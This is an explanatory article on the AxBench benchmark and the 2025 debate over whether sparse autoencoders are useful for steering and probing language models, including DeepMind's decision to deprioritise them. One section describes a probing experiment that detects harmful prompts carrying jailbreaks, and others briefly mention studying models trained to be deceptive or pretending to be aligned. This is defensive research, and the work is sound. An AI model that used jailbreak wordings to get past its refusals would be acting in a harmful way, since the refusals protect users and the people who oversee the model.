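# AxBench and the Debate over the Usefulness of Sparse Autoencoders

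## What did AxBench test, and what did it find about sparse autoencoders?

AxBench is a benchmark for methods that read or alter what happens inside a language model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with prompting and finetuning on two tasks: recognising from a model's internal state whether a text contains a given concept, and making the model's answers express one. People cite the paper for the result in its title, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders." Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora of Stanford University are equal first authors. The preprint came out in January 2025, and the paper appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues.

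Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person can name. In 2024 they were among the most prominent tools in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both built very large ones. AxBench measured how useful these parts are, not long before Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave their SAE work lower priority.

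### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. AxBench uses two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 26 and 42 layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, which makes it possible to talk about directions in that space.

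A single neuron, one of the numbers a model computes, is generally active for many unrelated things, rather than for one concept as researchers once hoped. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, which is that a model represents concepts as directions and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If this is right, the concepts are present but mixed together, and the task is to separate them.

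An SAE attempts this in two steps. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the first, the encoder, as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation vector of one token, and f(x) is a much longer list, with one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the Gemma Scope SAEs it does so by cutting off every entry that falls below a threshold, and the training process learns a separate threshold for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from what is left:

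x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and x̂ and the number of features in use, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each activation closely from few features.

The number of features active at once is small relative to the total. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and the largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

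Nobody tells an SAE which concepts to look for, which is much of its appeal, but it also means that the features have no names. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way to name them, which is to collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the SAEs that AxBench would use, shows a feature that is active at "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and at "socks" in "knock their socks off", and whose label relates to idioms. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has machine-written labels like this for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Each label is a guess about what activates a feature. The labelling procedure doesn't test how the model's output changes when someone activates the feature by hand.

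### Steering, and the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering means switching a feature on by hand. Every feature has a direction d, so while the model is generating text, one can replace the activations h at some layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength. The remaining layers then run on the changed activations. A variant, clamping, runs the activations through the SAE and holds the feature's value at a fixed level, whatever the text.

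Anthropic made the idea famous in May 2024 with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and weakly active on similar bridges and other landmarks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped this feature to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, the company let the public talk to a model with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not added a hidden prompt or finetuned the model.

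This is very strong evidence that the feature has something to do with the bridge, but weak evidence about SAE steering in general. It concerns one feature out of millions, and Templeton and colleagues say that they chose their introductory examples for their straightforward interpretations and that these do not represent the dictionary as a whole. No one scored the answers or tried to get the same effect by simpler means. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) calls the earlier experiments "qualitative". A model that recommends the toll road to everyone is also not much help with other questions, but a demonstration meant to amuse does not have to treat that as a drawback.

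### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the Neuronpedia labels of Gemma Scope features, using 500 for each task. They ran the tests at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Drawing the concepts from SAE labels seems to favor the SAEs, because every concept in the test has its own feature, at least according to the labels.

The other methods have no dictionary to look things up in, so they need examples. For each concept Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 short training texts, some with the concept and some without. The methods differ in what they make of these:

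- Difference-in-means (DiffMean) averages the activations over the texts with the concept, averages them over the texts without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction. There is nothing to train.
- A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation vector so as to tell the two sets of texts apart. The weights form a direction too.
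- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues devised themselves, learns one direction per concept for both jobs. Adding the direction should make the model more likely to produce texts with the concept, and the strength of the activations along it should show whether the concept is present.
- LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning, leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. It serves as a baseline for steering, as does simply prompting the model to bring the concept in.

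AxBench tests the same SAE with two ways of choosing a feature. The method called SAE uses the feature whose published label supplied the concept, so it does not need the 144 training texts. SAE-A chooses a feature without the label, by searching the dictionary for the one that best separates the training texts with the concept from those without it.

For concept detection, each method scores texts it has not seen, and the benchmark reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

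To test steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions for each concept from Alpaca-Eval, a standard collection of requests to chat models, and had the steered model answer them. The instructions were unrelated to the concept. For example, a model steered towards idioms might have to explain a recipe, and the ideal answer would explain it properly while using idioms. They tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept, and reported results on the other half. The choice of strength matters a great deal, because steering has no visible effect if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong. Five instructions are a small sample for choosing a strength, but much of the noise should average out over 500 concepts.

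A language model, GPT-4o mini, then graded each answer three times from 0 to 2: for how well it incorporated the concept (c), for how well it related to the instruction (i), and for fluency (f). Critics have since questioned the judge's reliability. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with a score of 0 whenever any grade is 0. Suppose an answer brings in the concept fully, follows the instruction only in part, and reads well. Its grades are 2, 1 and 2, and the score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An ordinary average would give 1.67, which is not so different. The difference shows when something fails outright. A fluent, helpful answer with no sign of the concept gets 0, 2 and 2, which averages to 1.33 but scores 0 on AxBench. Without that rule, a method could collect a respectable score by doing nothing to the model at all.

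The rule allows only five scores for a single answer (0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2), as noted by dlouapre, a developer who tried to repeat the bridge demonstration with an open model and the Eiffel Tower. Because no score falls between 0 and 1, an average well below 1 means that most answers scored 0, not that the method usually works a little.

### What the tests found

On detection, DiffMean had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the SAE entry had 0.695. This means that, given one text with the concept and one without it, DiffMean, which subtracts two averages, scores the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time. The SAE feature whose label names the concept does so about 70% of the time. The SAE result is better than chance but poor for a feature that is supposed to represent the concept.

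On steering, prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. LoRA scored 0.615, and the other methods scored lower, as shown below. The figures by layer are from the leaderboard in the code repository, Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, which does not list LoRA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and linear artificial tomography (LAT) does something similar with differences between pairs of activations.

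| Model and layer | Prompting | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | SAE | SAE-A | LAT | PCA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.095 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.108 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
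| Average | 0.894 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.098 |

Because the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 of every 100 SAE-steered answers scored 0. In those answers, the model left out the concept, ignored the instruction, or stopped making sense, even though Wu and colleagues had picked the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. Prompting also failed often, but similar arithmetic shows that at least 44 of every 100 prompted answers scored above 0.

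Prompting scores rose from around 0.7 on the 2B model to almost 1.1 on the 9B model, while SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 throughout. Two models of modest size are a weak basis for a trend, but nothing in the table suggests that SAE steering was about to catch up. The bridge feature worked strikingly in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that is a different model with a different SAE.

The main SAE results come from adding the feature's direction, whereas Anthropic clamped the feature in its Golden Gate Bridge example. When Wu and colleagues clamped the features instead, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. So the difference in technique does not explain the contrast with Anthropic's result either, at least on the Gemma models.

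HyperSteer, a newer trained method, has overtaken prompting at the top of the leaderboard. Its average of 0.917 covers only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on the same two. The leaderboard also now includes an SAE entry that uses differently chosen features and scores much higher than the original SAE entry.

### Two results that the title hides

SAEs did badly at detection, but they did not come last at steering, as the paper's title might suggest. The linear probe, PCA and LAT all had 144 texts to learn from, and all three steered less well than an SAE feature that someone had picked by reading its label. Among the simple baselines that work on the activations, only DiffMean beat SAEs at steering. Its lead was wide at the earlier layer of each model (0.297 against 0.177, and 0.322 against 0.191) and narrower at the later layer (0.178 against 0.151, and 0.158 against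 0.140). Even DiffMean failed on at least three answers in four. Prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 scored well above all the other methods, and SAEs were in the upper part of the weaker group.

SAEs are still a poor steering tool, and prompting is a better way to make a model talk about a topic. But AxBench's results suggest that the trouble isn't only with unsupervised dictionaries, because most of the methods that use labelled data to derive a direction from the activations also did poorly. One direction per concept can be enough, since ReFT-r1 steers that way too and scored more than three times as high as the SAEs. ReFT-r1's training differs by taking account of what the direction does to the model's output, whereas DiffMean, the probe and the SAE all get their directions from describing activations.

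The second result comes from comparing the two SAE entries. In detection, replacing the labelled feature with the one that best fits the examples (SAE-A) raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to DiffMean. In most cases, then, the dictionary did contain a feature that tracked the concept well, but the label was attached to a different one, so the poor detection score is largely due to the labels. However, SAE-A needs the same labelled texts as DiffMean, which detects concepts slightly better by subtracting two averages and doesn't require training an SAE.

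SAE-A's features were much better than SAE's at detecting concepts but no better at steering, where SAE-A scored 0.157 and SAE 0.165. Similarly, the linear probe, which is trained only to classify text, was the weakest steering method in the table. This is probably because a direction can reliably indicate that a concept is present without being one that later layers use to predict the next word. SAE-A's features were selected for how they respond to text, which doesn't favour features that affect the output.

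Wu and colleagues point to the labels as a limitation. Most of those on Neuronpedia came from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, two small and cheap models, and may describe a surface pattern in the example texts while missing what the feature responds to more generally. This matters because a label both selects the SAE's feature and defines the concept the judge looks for. A wrong label doesn't affect DiffMean and ReFT-r1, which learn from texts written to match it, but the SAE has to produce the labelled concept with a feature that may encode something else. Taking the concepts from SAE labels seems to favor the SAE, but it can therefore hurt its score. The SAE-A results don't show how much of the steering gap this explains, because SAE-A replaces a feature chosen by its label with one chosen by its activations, and neither choice tests whether the feature can steer.

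## How was AxBench used in the 2025 case against sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, two months after the AxBench preprint came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The news mattered because the team had built the Gemma Scope SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They cite AxBench among their reasons, but base most of their argument on their own experiment.

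### The harmful-intent experiment

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against the right answers. Smith and colleagues instead evaluated SAEs on downstream tasks, meaning tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already be useful for something easier.

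The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. Jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, make this harder. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and ordinary requests from two public collections. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, and others came with an instruction that made them harmless, such as to count the words in the text. The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differed in kind from the training data. They came from other collections and had new jailbreaks and new instructions that made harmful requests harmless, such as to repeat the text in capitals. A classifier that had learned only the surface features of the training prompts should do badly on these examples.

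Smith and colleagues thought that SAEs might help probes generalize better. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation vector, so it has more chances to pick up accidental patterns than a probe limited to a few SAE features. If those features represent concepts such as danger or violence, the SAE probe should rely on them and work well on new prompts.

Instead, a linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The linear probe, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. The team suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on enough real chat data, so it finetuned them on conversations. This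 closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

After finetuning, the best single SAE feature came close to the linear probe in some cases. Because the linear probe was almost perfect, SAEs could at best match it. The linear probe also benefited from SAEs, since the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the datasets.

In a comparison that is harder to explain away, Smith and colleagues trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, without limiting it to a few features. On new in-distribution prompts, this probe was only about 0.002 worse than a probe on the original activations, but out of distribution it was 0.048 worse, or 0.039 with a finetuned SAE. The SAE had evidently discarded information the probe needed.

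### The parallel results

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They then cited negative results from three other projects, one on probing, one on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and one, AxBench, on steering.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger probing project than DeepMind's. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that work on the original activations, including logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe.

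An SAE loses information, so the researchers did not expect it to outperform other methods when clean data was plentiful. They therefore made the data worse by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as one in twenty examples, or flipping up to half of the labels. For eight datasets, they also changed the test texts, for instance by translating them.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their main method of comparison a "quiver of arrows". It simulates a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which is set aside for this choice. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the chosen methods on fresh test data. This prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever one scored best on the test by chance. With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an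 SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. With scarce or imbalanced data, adding them brought no meaningful improvement on average. Validation data would be misleading where the labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, so in those cases they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes did worse on average.

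In one failure case, a feature that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 for recognising sentences with the phrase "living room", but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature was active on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, so a probe that relies on it will fail in French no matter how well it is trained.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a way to use the whole text too, and the share fell to 8.7%. In a post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win,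 say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but that the improvement disappeared once the two researchers had worked hard enough on the baseline.

The unlearning result is more mixed. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They looked for features that were often active on such material but rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to a negative value whenever they activated. Setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect. Setting one well-chosen feature to a negative value made the model lose some of the knowledge and little else.

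To match RMU, an existing method based on finetuning, Farrell and colleagues had to change several features at once. The model then did worse than an RMU-trained model on unrelated questions about subjects such as history and geography, although it still seemed better at predicting ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs, or the ways of intervening with them, would have to improve to compete.

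### What AxBench added

Smith and colleagues cited AxBench only for steering, although its detection results were closer to their own experiment.

Unlike the other evidence, AxBench came from a separate group. The other two projects had authors who also signed the DeepMind post:

| Project | What the SAEs were for | Main competition | Authors in common with the DeepMind post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classifying texts | Logistic regression and four other methods | Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda |
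| Farrell and colleagues | Removing knowledge | RMU | Arthur Conmy |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering and detecting concepts | Prompting, finetuning and directions learned from examples | None |

The two groups weren't fully independent, since Wu and colleagues thank Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, for advice on choosing SAE features. But Wu's group reached a similar conclusion with its own methods, which makes it less likely that the DeepMind researchers and their collaborators were simply using SAEs badly.

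It is weaker evidence that the SAEs themselves were typical. All of these projects used Gemma Scope for at least some of their main results, so a flaw specific to Gemma Scope could have affected them all. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group, so this is less of a worry for probing, but AxBench's steering results have no such check.

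### What DeepMind decided, and why

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind paused their work on understanding and improving SAEs but kept them as a tool, so AxBench did not make DeepMind abandon SAEs. They wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and that they expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour in a model. But they no longer hoped that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team planned to turn to other subjects, such as models that researchers train to be deceptive in order to study them, and said it might return to SAEs if someone made progress on their main problems.

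AxBench was also a small part of the reasoning. In a public exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, Nanda gave several reasons. First, several attempts at downstream tasks had failed. He named probing and unlearning as examples and left steering to an "etc". Second, SAEs themselves had defects, such as missing features and features that stayed inactive on texts where they should have been active. Third, the few successes seemed niche or contrived. Smith and colleagues mention one in which SAEs helped to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming and a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily. They gave little weight to any single failure, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where SAEs clearly beat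 the alternatives.

The team moved further in the same direction over the following months. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on problems where researchers can measure progress. Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

### Evidence against SAEs, or against interpretability?

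Marks thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its probes. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs. Even an SAE that split the activations into perfectly understandable parts, with nothing missing, might not have beaten an ordinary probe. The result would then show a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where Marks saw no strong reason to expect it to help.

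Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent, and that it counts against them if linear probes can do this and SAEs can't. Nanda would have been happy with SAEs that came close to the probes, but took the size of the gap to mean that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, unless harmful intent isn't a true concept. Team members disagreed about how much this one experiment should count.

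Marks then argued more generally that defects such as poor reconstruction are evidence against SAEs in particular, but that when an obvious method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, it almost always shows that the task needs interpretability less than people thought. Marks would count a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only to sort texts and do nothing else with the direction it learns. Conmy largely agreed and had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, but still thought SAEs were performing poorly for the effort the field had put into them.

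Kantamneni and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, are on the other side of the debate but give Marks's first point some support. They accept that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. That could explain why SAE probes did no better than the alternatives, but it does less to explain why they did worse. The probe on the SAE's reconstruction provides better evidence, because it was a full linear probe and did not depend on the idea that a few concepts generalise better. It still did worse than the probe on the original activations, and Marks accepts poor reconstruction as evidence about SAEs.

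The objection applies to only part of AxBench. Prompting is clearly not an interpretability method, so its better results are a reason to doubt steering through activations in general, whichever method finds the direction. Wu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

The objection does not apply to DiffMean, because steering with it uses the direction it found. That makes DiffMean an interpretability method by Marks's own test, so its lead over SAEs does count against SAEs in particular, as does ReFT-r1's much larger lead. Someone who accepts the objection therefore has to set aside AxBench's most striking comparison, between prompting and SAEs, but still has a smaller result against SAEs.

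In concept detection, DiffMean only sorts texts, so Marks would presumably treat it as an outside method. But the SAE's poor score points to a problem with the SAE and its labels, whether or not a simpler method can detect the concepts.

### How opinion shifted

Christopher Potts, AxBench's last-named author, complains that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight, and that attitudes shifted only when influential insiders began to criticise SAEs. Potts calls that shift irrational too, because people abruptly went from doubting one tool to doubting interpretability altogether. In August 2024, Potts had warned that the rush to SAEs seemed premature, because they had no record of practical successes that would justify neglecting other methods.

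Potts is not a neutral observer, but parts of the record fit his account. A few weeks after the AxBench preprint, Kantamneni and colleagues listed only two earlier negative results they knew of, and AxBench was not one of them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the early enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If Nanda's enthusiasm did so much to make SAEs popular, it isn't surprising that his doubts had more influence than a benchmark from Stanford.

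However, the DeepMind researchers cited AxBench within two months of its release. They also had their own evidence for changing their minds, having tested SAEs on a task they had picked because they thought SAEs might do well at it. Because they had built Gemma Scope themselves, their finding that it lost to a linear probe is hard to attribute to rivalry or to inexperience with SAEs.

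## Was AxBench's steering test fair to sparse autoencoders?

Unlike the DeepMind researchers, Wu and colleagues had not built the SAEs they criticised, and they had their own competing method. Several researchers have since argued that SAEs scored low on AxBench's steering test mainly because of how the benchmark used them. They object to its choice of features, the labels that defined its concepts, and its scoring.

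### The choice of features

AxBench took each feature's label from Neuronpedia, where labels describe the texts that activate a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that these labels are a poor guide to the effect of amplifying a feature. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in a text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

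To tell them apart, they use the logit lens, a technique that multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix with which the model turns its final activations into predictions. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that are also on the list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature, and look at the prediction for the next token:

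output score = P(amplified) − P(original), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The factor in brackets is close to 1 for tokens near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly the increase in the listed token's probability.

One feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature, linked to "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features score high on both measures. Input features are common in early layers, and output features are common in the last third of the model.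 This could explain why SAE-A's features were better at detection but not at steering.

Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's SAE test again on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out features with low output scores. They compared the results with the published scores of the other methods:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
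| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean, published | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is true relative to the published SAE scores. Relative to their own unfiltered rerun, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement came from rerunning the test, which raised the unfiltered features' score from 0.140 to 0.387, almost level with ReFT-r1's published score.

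Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could account for this, but their appendix describes further changes. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini to grade the answers. They also matched the instructions to the concept's genre, so a concept from mathematics came with a mathematics problem, and the answer might well contain the concept without any steering. Finally, they averaged the grades for each concept before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, another follows the instruction but omits the concept, and both are fluent. On AxBench, both score 0. Averaging first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score and can raise it a lot, so the rerun's scores are not comparable with the published ones.

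The filter also drops concepts from the average instead of finding better features for them. Arad and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 concepts per layer were left. In their sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, and the best AxBench results come from a threshold of 0.1. The published scores for DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts, including those for which the SAE had no suitable feature. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, since a feature passes the filter only if it strongly promotes specific words.

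Better evidence supports the underlying idea that an easily understood feature need not steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe features and then predict which new texts would activate them, and they measured steering with AxBench's method. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better at steering about 65% of the time.

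Without feature selection, these SAEs had average steering scores between 0.133 and 0.171, close to AxBench's 0.165. None of them came from Gemma Scope, and one of the three models, Qwen-2.5-3B, wasn't a Gemma model. AxBench's low scores are therefore unlikely to come from a flaw specific to Gemma Scope.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This method raised the average scores to between 0.289 and 0.399, compared with 0.233 to 0.292 for Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% advantage over the output score, but this is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected features. Compared directly, the new scores are 41%, 37%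 and 13% higher on the three models. These figures are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best.

AxBench's rule of one feature per concept may also have handicapped SAEs, which often split a concept among several similar features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with a hundred or more features at once to change a model's sentiment, make it less toxic, or handle conflicts between pieces of knowledge. The usual method ranks features by how much they differ between texts with and without the desired behaviour, then takes the highest-ranked ones. When Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, some of these sets did better than the top 100. Their own method adds features similar to the highest-ranked ones.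 It helped in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them.

One of this study's baselines adds the difference between average activations, much like DiffMean. In five of the six combinations of model and task, all four existing SAE methods had higher success rates than this baseline. These SAE methods need labelled examples, and the tasks concern broad behaviours rather than narrow concepts, so the result doesn't overturn AxBench's. But it suggests that DiffMean's lead over a single SAE feature may not extend to large sets of features.

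### Better labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the Neuronpedia labels with the tags that users put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. If a feature was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, they treated this as a prediction that the post had a certain tag, which they checked against the post's real tags. They left out rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches.

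This produced simple labels such as "dinosaur" and "alcohol". When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up the alcohol feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered correctly and added a reminder to drink responsibly. That response scored 1.5. For several forums, the average steering score was about the same as LoRA's published AxBench score, but still below prompting. SAE features scored almost as high as prompting for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got results broadly in line with AxBench's low SAE scores. This makes a more generous test a less likely explanation for their improvement than for the improvement Arad and colleagues found.

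However, the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not Jørgensen and Hansen's. They also used sparser SAEs than AxBench, and layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, probably because they were clearer to the model. LoRA and DiffMean might also have improved, but no one tested them with the new labels. The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the only baseline Jørgensen and Hansen ran on the new concepts was prompting, and SAEs did not outperform it.

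Keeping the 50 best matches also makes the task easier. In AxBench, the method has to steer the model toward a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for concepts that the dictionary already represented well. They show convincingly that some SAE features have accurate labels and steer fairly well, which AxBench's averages could lead a reader to doubt, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept a user wants.

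Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so choosing good features also helped. But leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which doesn't fit well with Arad and colleagues' emphasis on it. Perhaps a feature that is active throughout posts on a topic is already a better candidate for steering than one that responds to a single word. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

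Jørgensen and Hansen seem to be mistaken in criticizing AxBench for using the same steering strength for all features. Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data. They had 20 instructions per feature and repeatedly divided them between choosing the strength and testing it, while AxBench had five for each purpose. That should make their choice of strength more reliable, but it is a much smaller criticism than the one they made.

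### The judge

Jørgensen and Hansen call AxBench's judge GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o mini in another. According to Wu and colleagues' appendix, it was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, and it had to explain each grade before giving it. Wu and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of the three grades because, with a single prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction.

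Some of the judge's grades are still debatable. Jørgensen and Hansen list answers that got 0 for the concept although they seem related to it. With a "training" feature turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. With a "Spain" feature, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. With a "cavalry" feature, it explained a sentence about a horse. These grades are harsh, but in three of the four published examples the answer also got 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so a higher concept grade would not have changed the overall score.

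A strict judge matters for the comparison only if it is stricter with some methods than with others. It could be, because a sparse autoencoder feature with a slightly wrong label tends to produce text that is close to the concept but doesn't match it. The judge, GPT-4o mini, also wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline and the training texts for methods such as DiffMean and ReFT-r1, so it may have favoured output that resembled its own. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such a bias in a small trial with Danish bachelor students. The students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some grades, but the trial found no clear evidence that the judge favoured any method.

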